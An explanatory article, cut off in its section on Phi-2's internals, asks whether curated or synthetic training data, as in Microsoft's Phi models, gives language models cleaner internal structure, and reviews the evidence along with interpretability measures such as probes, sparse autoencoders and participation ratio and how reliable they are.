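# Does curated training data give language models cleaner internal structure? The evidence from Phi-2 and from controlled experiments

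## The Phi models and the idea that better data makes a clearer model

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft has released since 2023. A language model is a program that predicts how text will continue. Developers had mostly improved these models by making them larger and training them on more text from the web. The Phi team kept its models small and focused on improving the training text instead. It filtered code and web pages for educational value and used larger models to write textbooks and exercises. The Phi models matched competitors several times their size on many standard tests.

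Some people infer from this success that text of such quality also gives a model tidier internals, making it easier for researchers to find what the model has learned and how it arrives at its answers. That claim needs its own evidence, separate from test scores.

### What there is to see inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a large body of text, the corpus, from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples.

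Phi models are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first Phi model, phi-1, has 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

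Each layer contains attention heads and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and phi-1 has 32 of them per layer. In the sentence "Marie lost her keys", a head can bring information about "Marie" to the position of "her". The MLP processes each token separately. In phi-1, it expands the 2,048 numbers into 8,192 intermediate values, then compresses them back to 2,048. The units that produce the intermediate values are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

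Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but nothing labels what they represent. By the figures above, phi-1 has 768 attention heads and nearly 200,000 neurons, and no engineer assigned a function to any of them. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain the computation step by step. In a typical study, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the hidden states, and looks for a pattern that tracks some property, such as whether the sentence is in French. The researcher then alters that pattern and checks whether the output changes as expected. This is fairly easy when the property has a simple pattern of its own, but much harder when the same numbers also represent several unrelated properties, because changing one then disturbs the others.

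### From phi-1 to Phi-2

The Phi project grew out of TinyStories, an earlier experiment with very small models and machine-written children's stories. Its first product, in June 2023, was a model for writing Python code. Gunasekar and colleagues had looked through random samples of the code that other developers used for training, and found much of it poor for learning. Many files made no sense without other files, and many only set constants or configured windows. The real algorithms were often inside long, badly documented functions. The code was also skewed toward certain topics. The researchers conjectured that a model would learn better from text that was like a good textbook, which they described as "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced".

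They acted on the conjecture by filtering existing data and generating new data. For the filtering, they started with over 35 billion tokens of Python code and programming questions from public collections. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, rate about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, then trained a small classifier to imitate those ratings and used it to cut the whole collection to about 6 billion tokens. For the new data, they used GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, to write just under 1 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and later 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A plain request for a textbook tends to produce the same few lessons, so they varied the topic and intended audience between requests. They kept some details of this process secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot rebuild the corpus exactly.

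The main test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in which the model gets a description of a function and must write the code. Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6% of them on the first attempt. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens of training data, solved 33.6%, and GPT-4 solved 67%. Before training on the exercises, phi-1 solved 29%, so much of its lead came from a small set of examples in nearly the same format as the test. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for overlap with the test problems, but the similarity in format is harder to remove.

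The same work contains a cleaner test of the filter. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval, even after 96,000 steps. A model of the same size trained on the filtered part reached 17.68% after 36,000 steps, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised the score to 20.12%. Both sets of code came from the same sources, and the weaker model trained for longer, so the filter probably caused the rise from 12.19% to 17.68%. This is good evidence that selecting data improves performance at this scale.

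In September 2023 the team moved from code to common sense and general knowledge. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) kept the architecture of phi-1 and added roughly 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text, generated from 20,000 chosen topics. Combined with phi-1's data, this made a corpus of about 30 billion tokens, of which only the 6 billion tokens of filtered code had not been written by a model. The new model, phi-1.5, trained on 150 billion tokens in total, going through the corpus several times. It did best on problems with several steps. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, it scored 40.2% by writing small programs, against 14.6% for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, which has exam questions from dozens of subjects, phi-1.5 scored lower than Llama 2, 37.6% against 45.3%. Training on synthetic textbooks seems to have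 helped more with reasoning than with breadth of knowledge.

Phi-2 followed in December 2023. It has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, in several passes over a mixture of synthetic text and filtered web text. The announcement, Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, gives less detail about the data than the two earlier papers and doesn't break down the mixture. Besides the data, it describes how the team "embedded" the knowledge of phi-1.5 in the larger model, which sped up training and raised the scores. Phi-2 is a base model, with no fine-tuning to follow instructions and no training on human preferences.

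The claim that drew most attention was that Phi-2 "matches or outperforms models up to 25x larger". The larger model is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the published averages only partly support the claim. Phi-2 is well ahead on coding (53.7 against 38.3) and nearly level on common-sense reasoning (68.8 against 69.2). It is behind on mathematics (61.1 against 64.1), language understanding (62.0 against 67.6) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (59.2 against 66.5). These scores are still remarkable for a model of its size. Microsoft Research acknowledged that public test questions may leak into training data, and reported similar trends on its own private tests.

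### How the recipe changed

Later Phi models made more use of web text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Phi-3 models learned first from filtered web text and then from a mostly synthetic mixture. While developing Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter trial model only on synthetic text. It beat its Phi-3 predecessor on most benchmarks but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Models of this kind also made up more false statements. The final mixture was therefore 40% synthetic text, 15% web text that a model had rewritten, 15% filtered web text, 20% code, and 10% books, papers and similar sources. Microsoft introduced Phi-4-reasoning in April 2025, and The Decoder reports that its fine-tuning used worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini.

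| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen in pretraining | Main ingredients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | just over 50 billion | filtered code, synthetic textbooks | Gunasekar and colleagues |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | synthetic textbooks, phi-1's data | Li and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | synthetic text, filtered web text | Microsoft Research |
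| Phi-4 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | synthetic text, web text, code, books and papers | Abdin and colleagues |

Microsoft's teams now differ on what counts as good data. In 2026, its Microsoft AI division built a much larger model and deliberately left model-written text out of pretraining. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a corpus of 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text, from which the team also tried to remove anything an AI had written. The team also found that the better data mixture depended on model size. It trained models on two mixtures, one heavy in science and mathematics and the other heavy in code, and measured how well they predicted unseen scientific text. Among the smaller models, the science-heavy mixture did better. At 23 billion active parameters (those used for any one token), that mixture led early in training and then fell behind. The team's explanation is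 that two of its sources were high-quality but repetitive, which helped a small model and held back a large one. If that is right, a result from a model the size of phi-1 may not hold for a model many times larger.

Microsoft is now using the Phi line less in its products. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced in November that Windows is replacing its built-in Phi Silica with a smaller model, Aion Instruct. Phi-2 remains useful for research on model internals because its parameters are public and it is small enough to study on modest hardware.

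### What Microsoft showed and what it suggested

The Phi papers' evidence on data quality consists of measurements of output, mostly test scores. The closest they come to discussing internals is a remark in the phi-1.5 paper. Li and colleagues noticed that phi-1.5, which learned general knowledge as well as code, was "quite close" in coding ability to phi-1, which learned only code. Small models usually lose accuracy when they learn such a mixture. Li and colleagues took the result as a sign that a model trained on textbook-like data "seems to store and access the knowledge more efficiently" than one trained on web data.

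That inference is weakly supported. Phi-1.5 scored 34.1% on HumanEval, a little above phi-1's score before it was fine-tuned on coding exercises but far below the finished phi-1's 50.6%. Even equal scores would not show how the models store what they learned, because two models can give the same answers by different means. One may have learned a general method for sorting a list, while another has memorised many similar sorting exercises. Telling them apart requires examining their hidden states, which the authors did not report doing.

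Microsoft's remarks about interpretability concern the models' size. Li and colleagues released phi-1.5 partly so that others could study its mechanisms, and they hoped its small size would make experiments easier. The Phi-2 announcement says the model's "compact size" makes it an "ideal playground for researchers", and includes mechanistic interpretability among the examples. A small model takes less compute to run and has fewer parts to examine. Microsoft offered no data on whether those parts are better organised than the parts of an equally small model trained on web text.

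Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text might be easier to learn from. In human writing, the next token can depend on a lot of reasoning that does not appear before it. A person may solve a math problem and then write the answer at the top, so a model in pretraining has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the work. A language model generates each token from the text before it, so another model could predict that token from the same text. Abdin and colleagues call this a form of "spoonfeeding". This plausibly explains faster learning, but it leaves open whether the model's internal structure would be cleaner. Orderly text might lead a model to learn a simple general procedure, or it might let the model predict well by learning the stylistic regularities of the model that wrote the text.

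Microsoft AI also connects training data to understanding a model, but its point is about provenance. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* argues that without an account of what shaped a model "we cannot fully understand its behavior". A developer who knows where every document came from can trace unwanted behavior back to its source, even if the model's hidden states are hard to interpret.

### The hypothesis

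The idea is that if two language models differ only in their pretraining text, the one trained on text selected, filtered or written for quality will represent the properties of its input more simply, and with less overlap between them, than the one trained on bulk web text.

The condition that the models differ *only* in their text is important because Phi-2 also differs from its usual rivals in size, length of training and what it inherited from phi-1.5. The claim also combines three ways of improving a corpus, which may have different effects. phi-1 used two of them, a filter for the code and a larger model to write the textbooks.

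If the hypothesis holds, developers could use data selection to make models easier to inspect and correct. A developer who finds that a model gives dangerous advice on some subject may want to change that without retraining. This can be done without affecting other behavior if the relevant property has its own simple pattern in the hidden states, but if that pattern overlaps with others, adjusting it damages them too. Interpretability researchers mostly study finished models and build better tools for reading them. Developers already spend heavily on choosing training data, and some of that effort could also make those tools work better. The factual losses of the all-synthetic trial model suggest that selecting data this way could also weaken a model's factual knowledge. And a mechanism found in an unusually tidy Phi model might not appear in the same form in models trained on ordinary web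 text, which would limit what researchers could conclude from it.

The general claim that better data gives a model clearer internal structure is unproven. No known published study compares Phi-2 with an otherwise identical model trained on web text, and controlled experiments on other models have had mixed results, depending on how the data changed and what the researchers measured. There is better evidence that some specific changes to training data make some kinds of information easier to read out of a model.

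## What "high-quality data" and "clean internal structure" mean, and how each is measured

Neither "high-quality data" nor "clean internal structure" has one agreed meaning. A filter that improves a corpus for one purpose can make it worse for another, and a model's internals can score well on one measure of structure and poorly on another. A comparison of two models tests a specific claim only if the researcher states which property of the training text differs and which measure of structure should change as a result.

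### What makes training text good

Noise includes garbled characters, broken formatting and stray text, such as a navigation menu in the middle of an article. Duplication is separate from noise, because even a well-written page can appear in a corpus thousands of times. Factual density is the number of distinct facts in a given length of text. Teaching style covers whether the text defines its terms, puts easy material before hard and works through examples. Diversity is the range of topics, genres and phrasings. Coverage of rare cases is whether uncommon facts and constructions appear often enough for a model to learn them. Toxicity includes insults, threats and profanity.

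These properties can vary independently. A telephone directory is clean and full of facts but contains no explanations. A bad-tempered forum thread about an obscure engine fault may be the only page on the web with the answer. The synthetic textbooks used to train phi-1 had a strong teaching style, but the Phi team had to work to make them diverse.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering text for quality or against toxicity affects language models. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of two public corpora, changing one aspect of the text at a time. Their quality filter was a classifier from earlier Google models that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing low-scoring pages improved the models' results on question-answering tests, even though it left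 less text to learn from. It also made the models produce more toxic text. Filtering out toxic pages made the output less toxic but weakened the test results. Text can be both high-quality and toxic. In one of the corpora, books had the longest and most readable documents, and also the most toxic. Longpre and colleagues concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. They also warned that "quality" in their results means only a good score from the classifier, and that a human reader might judge the text differently.

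Others have tried to express quality as a single number. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q, which is above 0 and at most 1:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. When Q is 1, this is the ordinary scaling law. A lower Q has the same effect as having fewer tokens. In a simple task with two possible labels, if a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the examples are as useful as (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%, as many clean ones.

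The formula doesn't specify how to calculate Q. Subramanyam and colleagues call that choice "application-dependent". In one version, Q = exp(−Δ), where Δ is a weighted sum of four faults: noise, poor coverage, repetition and synthetic text. This version has no separate terms for factual density, teaching style or toxicity. It also counts synthetic text as a fault, whereas the Phi team generated it to raise quality. The experiments varied only the amount of noise, so they don't show whether synthetic text raises or lowers quality.

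The value of a filter also depends on the developer's computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, sampled about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters. The mildest kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time, often repeating the same text. Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. Models with 330 million or more eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions.

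The crossover takes longer to reach as the pool of text grows. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook one of the stronger filters after about one pass through the 670 million tokens, but took about ten passes with a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues projected that for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, the crossover would come at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This projection extrapolates far beyond their experiments.

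Some text that looks worthless can help a model. Adding documents with their words in random order hurt the smallest models, but most of the amounts tested helped a 330-million-parameter model after long training. Words such as "France" and "Paris" still tend to occur together in these shuffled documents. Mohri and colleagues expect fluent falsehoods to do more harm, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it.

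As a possible explanation, they also suggest that a large enough model handles bad text with components that do not interact with those it uses for good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to keep them apart. They proved a result of this kind for a simple linear model. If language models behave the same way, a large one could have clean structure despite a dirty corpus, but the experiments measured only loss, not internal structure.

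Filtering still helps most developers. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports training Google's Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Selecting the text with a quality filter gave better results on eight tests than selecting it at random. A filter's advantage thus depends on model size and training length, much as Microsoft AI found for its two data mixtures.

### What "clean" can mean inside a model

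Most measures of structure start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of hidden states and adds the directions of all active concepts. The hidden state for a French contract would then contain some amount of both a "French" direction and a "law" direction.

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read in this way. The researcher collects hidden states from French and non-French sentences and trains a classifier that computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant. If the sum is positive, the classifier labels the sentence French. The probe's accuracy on new sentences measures linear separability, or how well a flat boundary divides the two groups.

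High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. The model with the higher accuracy is also not necessarily the better language model. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?* (2022) reports probing models for verb tense. At layer 12, accuracy was 83.9% for a model trained to predict the hidden words of a sentence, and 88.6% for one trained to predict a number calculated from the letters of those words, a task that has much less to do with language.

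Entanglement measures how much the directions of different features overlap. The measure comes from work on a toy model of feature storage. For a feature with direction fᵢ, it is

Eᵢ = max over all j ≠ i of |fᵢ · fⱼ| / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖fⱼ‖)

The fraction is the absolute cosine similarity of two directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the "French" and "law" directions each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. An English contract has a "law" value of 2 and a "French" value of 0. Measuring its hidden state along the "French" direction gives 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the text looks partly French. Steering has the same problem, because adding 2 units of "French" to a hidden state raises its "law" reading by 1.

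The highest entanglement in a set of directions is its mutual coherence, a standard quantity in signal processing. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that recovering a unique combination of features from noisy data requires low coherence or a similar condition. They also note that SAE dictionaries often contain both an item and its near opposite, which have an absolute similarity close to 1. These may be two ends of one scale, such as hot and cold, so a high score need not mean that unrelated concepts are mixed up.

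Sparse autoencoders provide a different test. An SAE approximates a hidden state as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is an item from the learned dictionary, b is a constant and most of the coefficients z are zero. The number of active items, those with nonzero coefficients, measures how simple the description is. Explained variance measures how accurate it is:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

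Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. By this test, a model is cleaner if its SAE needs fewer active items to reach the same explained variance. The two numbers have to appear together because improving one worsens the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that doubling the number of active items from 32 to 64 raised explained variance from 0.862 to 0.892 in a middle layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

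An SAE can use few items per hidden state and still spread a particular concept over many of them. Sparse probing tests for this by giving a probe access to only a few of the SAE's coefficients, sometimes just one. If one coefficient is enough to tell French from other languages, the concept is concentrated in that item. The concept is then easy to find and, if the item also affects the output, easy to change.

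A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates how a model gets from one thing to another, such as from a country to its capital. If s is the hidden state for the country and o is the hidden state from which the model produces the capital, the LRE is o ≈ Ws + b, with the same W and b for every country. It is faithful to the extent that it gives the same answers as the model. To test whether it is also causal, a researcher uses an approximate inverse of W to calculate the change to the hidden state for France that should make the model answer "Rome". The researcher then makes that change, runs the rest of the model and checks the answer. An LRE can predict the model's answers well but fail this test if it relies on information that the model doesn't use.

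The participation ratio measures how many directions the hidden states spread over, whatever those directions represent. The researcher calculates the covariance matrix of many hidden states and takes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which give the amount of variation along each of n perpendicular axes. The ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the variation is equal along four axes and zero along the rest, the ratio is 4. With variances of 9 and 1 along two axes, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one axis dominates. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) takes a low ratio to mean that a representation is concentrated in fewer directions. This is why some people associate a low ratio with simplicity.

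That association is weak. *Transient Chaos in BERT* (2021) reports that BERT, an early language model from Google, had a higher value after pretraining than before. If lower meant cleaner, the untrained network would be cleaner than the trained one. A lower participation ratio can also come with higher entanglement. If a model gives each of three unrelated, equally strong features its own perpendicular axis, the participation ratio is 3 and the entanglement is 0. If it packs them into a plane at angles of 120 degrees, the ratio falls to 2 and the entanglement rises to 0.5.

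The ratio also depends on how a researcher calculates it. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that a sample of N hidden states can vary along at most N − 1 axes, so 200 sentences cannot give a ratio above 199 even if the hidden state has thousands of dimensions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that values are smaller if the researcher does not first subtract the average, because the average direction then dominates. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) describes some of its own participation ratios as "nonsensical". "Fewer dimensions" is also ambiguous. Using other methods, the same paper found that shuffling the words of a text increased the linear dimension of the hidden states but decreased the nonlinear dimension, which counts the coordinates needed to locate a point on a curved surface.

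In a broader sense, a representation has clean structure if it is unified and factored. It is unified if the model handles a property in the same way wherever it occurs, and factored if the model can change one property without disturbing others. In a factored representation of coloured shapes, going from a red circle to a blue circle shifts the hidden state in the same way as going from a red square to a blue square. According to the fractured-representation hypothesis, ordinary training often fails to produce unified, factored representations. There is no standard score for this kind of structure, but the RAVEL benchmark tests part of it by changing one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, and checking whether unrelated attributes stay the same.

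Some orderly structures do not fit the idea of one direction per concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface. Moving a hidden state gradually along such a surface changed the model's output smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does. A loop needs at least two dimensions, and an SAE may break it into many items that each cover a small part. A researcher who looked at those items only separately would mistake a simple shape for disorder.

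### Two dictionaries for the same hidden states

Measures that rely on an SAE have a further problem, because different dictionaries can describe the same hidden states equally well. For example, a model's hidden states might have only two numbers, with French text adding 2 to the first and legal text adding 2 to the second. Dictionary A has one item for each number, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has the same items rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

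| Text | Hidden state | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, not legal | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Legal, not French | (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| French and legal | (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every hidden state perfectly, apart from rounding. The items in each are at right angles, so entanglement is zero in both. But the first coefficient in A identifies French text on its own, while a probe on B needs both coefficients to reach 100% accuracy. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the best rule based on one of B's coefficients is right 75% of the time. By the test of concentration, the same model therefore looks clean with A and messy with B.

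(Many SAEs allow only positive coefficients. Such an SAE can represent the −1.41 by adding the opposite of the second item to its dictionary, and the number of active items does not change.)

This works for a rotation of any size. If D is the matrix of dictionary items, z the coefficients and R a rotation, then (DR)(Rᵀz) = Dz, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. SAE training is supposed to choose between such dictionaries by favouring the one with fewer active items, but here that depends on the text. A uses one item for text that is only French or only legal and two for text that is both, while B does the opposite. If French contracts are more common than the two single categories together, B is the sparser dictionary. Two researchers could therefore study the same model with different text and disagree about whether it has a separate item for French.

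A probe applied directly to the hidden states avoids this difficulty because it does not use a dictionary. Its accuracy and the participation ratio are the same in both cases.

Real SAEs have many more items than the hidden state has dimensions, which leaves even more room for alternatives. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many combinations of dictionary and coefficients can give the same reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with the same dictionary can still reconstruct hidden states equally accurately while activating different items.

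### How far the instruments can be trusted

Large SAEs have too many items for people to inspect, so researchers often use a language model instead. They give the model passages in which an item is active, and it writes a description, such as "names of medicines". A language model then uses the description to predict whether the item is active in other passages. The item's automated interpretability score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

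A high score does not show that the model under study has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. The random copies scored lower than the trained models at the smallest sizes, but the scores overlapped at the largest. Scores dropped to about chance only when the model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

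One possible explanation is that text already has much of the structure that SAEs are trained to find. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that pattern well enough for an SAE to find a feature that responds to a particular word. The description "the word *serendipitous*" would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned any computation.

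Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the items responded to. They measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if items there represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, most items in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. A comparison of two language models is therefore more convincing if it includes randomised copies and checks what kinds of concept the SAEs find.

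In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE. In some versions they fixed the dictionary items at random directions or kept them close to where they started, and in another they fixed the part that determines when each item is active. On real models, these restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers.

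They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The data had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This is a particular problem for research on training data, because a curated corpus may cover rare facts better or worse than the web does, and an SAE could miss that difference entirely.

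Training an SAE twice on the same model also gives different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values. They counted an item as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. SAEs with 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. An older SAE design gave more consistent results than the TopK design, which allows a fixed number of active items.

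To find out what the unstable items do, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each item reappeared, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of items reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing stable items damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing several times as many unstable ones. The unstable items mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

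Together, the unstable items still covered much the same region of the space in each run, though the SAEs divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, which is the rotation problem on a larger scale. When the researchers repeated the GPT-2 experiment with random parameters, almost all of the stable items disappeared. Stability across seeds therefore detects learning that automated interpretability can miss, and the stable items are safer to compare between models.

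The items an SAE finds can also depend on how much data it was trained on, even when its reconstruction is good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of hidden states with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full version. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the items had a close match in the full version, compared with 29% when the SAE was trained on 50 million tokens.

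They also chose the hidden states either at random or to be as varied as possible. The varied samples gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, even though the language model was the same. A researcher comparing a model trained on textbooks with one trained on web pages would therefore need to train both SAEs on the same amount of the same text. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the SAEs' training data.

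*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard collection for evaluating SAEs. It ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, using five items | 0.800 | 0.008 |
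| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, success in changing the target attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 items | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 items | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Two of the benchmarks failed more basic tests. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting a few SAE items can break a misleading association, such as between being a doctor and being male. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the items for one category, such as a profession, leaves other categories intact. When Chanin deleted 500 items, both scores got worse as the SAE trained. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, even at the usual setting of 10 deleted items. Chanin advises against using either benchmark.

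Sparse probing did better. On the artificial data, its scores correlated with how accurately an SAE had recovered the true features, at 0.70 when the probe used one item and 0.76 when it used four. For rarer features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.23, as they should be for a valid test. The most reliable version was sae-probes, which covers 113 datasets, compared with five in the original.

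Even the better benchmarks were often unreliable for small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and examined 34 scores. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. If a change in training data had a similarly small effect on a language model's structure, comparing one SAE per model could easily show the effect in the wrong direction.

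## What researchers have found inside Phi-2

Researchers have mostly studied Phi-2 as one of several small public models, to learn how language models work in general. None of these studies was designed to test the effect of its training data, but several report the same measurement for Phi-2 and for models trained without a textbook-style corpus. Phi-2 doesn't differ consistently from those models. It resembles Llama 2 on one measure and is closest to Alibaba's Qwen models on another. The clearest difference is that the later Phi models have many more neurons whose effect on the output is easy to interpret, but this has several possible causes besides clean data.

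### How the layers divide the work

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi, represented by phi-1, phi-1.5 and Phi-2. In their main experiment, they deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. They did this in most detail for GPT-2 and Pythia. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but the damage depended heavily on the layer. Deleting the first layer ruined every model, while deleting or swapping most middle layers had little effect. Scores on three standard tests followed a similar pattern across the model families.

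Lad and colleagues explain the pattern with four stages of processing. In the first few layers, attention heads join tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a long word. The next layers build up features of the text, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. From about the middle of the network, the layers turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers rule out unlikely candidates. To observe the later stages, the researchers converted the hidden state after each layer into next-token probabilities, which the model itself does only after the last layer. The probabilities stayed spread over many tokens in the early layers and began to concentrate on fewer tokens around the midpoint.

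If textbook-like data gave a model cleaner internal structure, its stages might be more distinct than those of other models. Lad and colleagues found the same broad sequence of stages in every model family they studied, so a model doesn't need curated text to develop it. However, they did not measure how sharply the stages separate, and they describe the boundaries as approximate, so they could have missed a modest advantage for Phi-2.

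Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of neighbouring layers from seven models, including Phi-2. To choose a block, they measured how much the hidden state turns on its way through:

d = (1/π) · arccos( (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

Here x is the last token's hidden state as it enters the block, and y is its hidden state as it leaves. The distance d is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For each block length, Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest average distance, connected the layers on either side, and briefly fine-tuned the model on web text to repair the connection. They then tested the shortened model on MMLU exam questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

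| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy fell to guessing |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Phi-2's MMLU accuracy held up fairly well until about eight of its 32 layers had been removed, then dropped suddenly. The repaired models' ability to predict ordinary web text declined much more gradually, with no sudden drop at that point.

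Phi-2 falls between Qwen and Mistral 7B in how well it tolerates the removal of layers, so it isn't exceptional in either direction. It is hard to say whether the hypothesis predicts more tolerance or less. A clean model should break sooner than others if each of its layers does a different job, but it might last longer if its knowledge is stored in a few layers and the others are removed.

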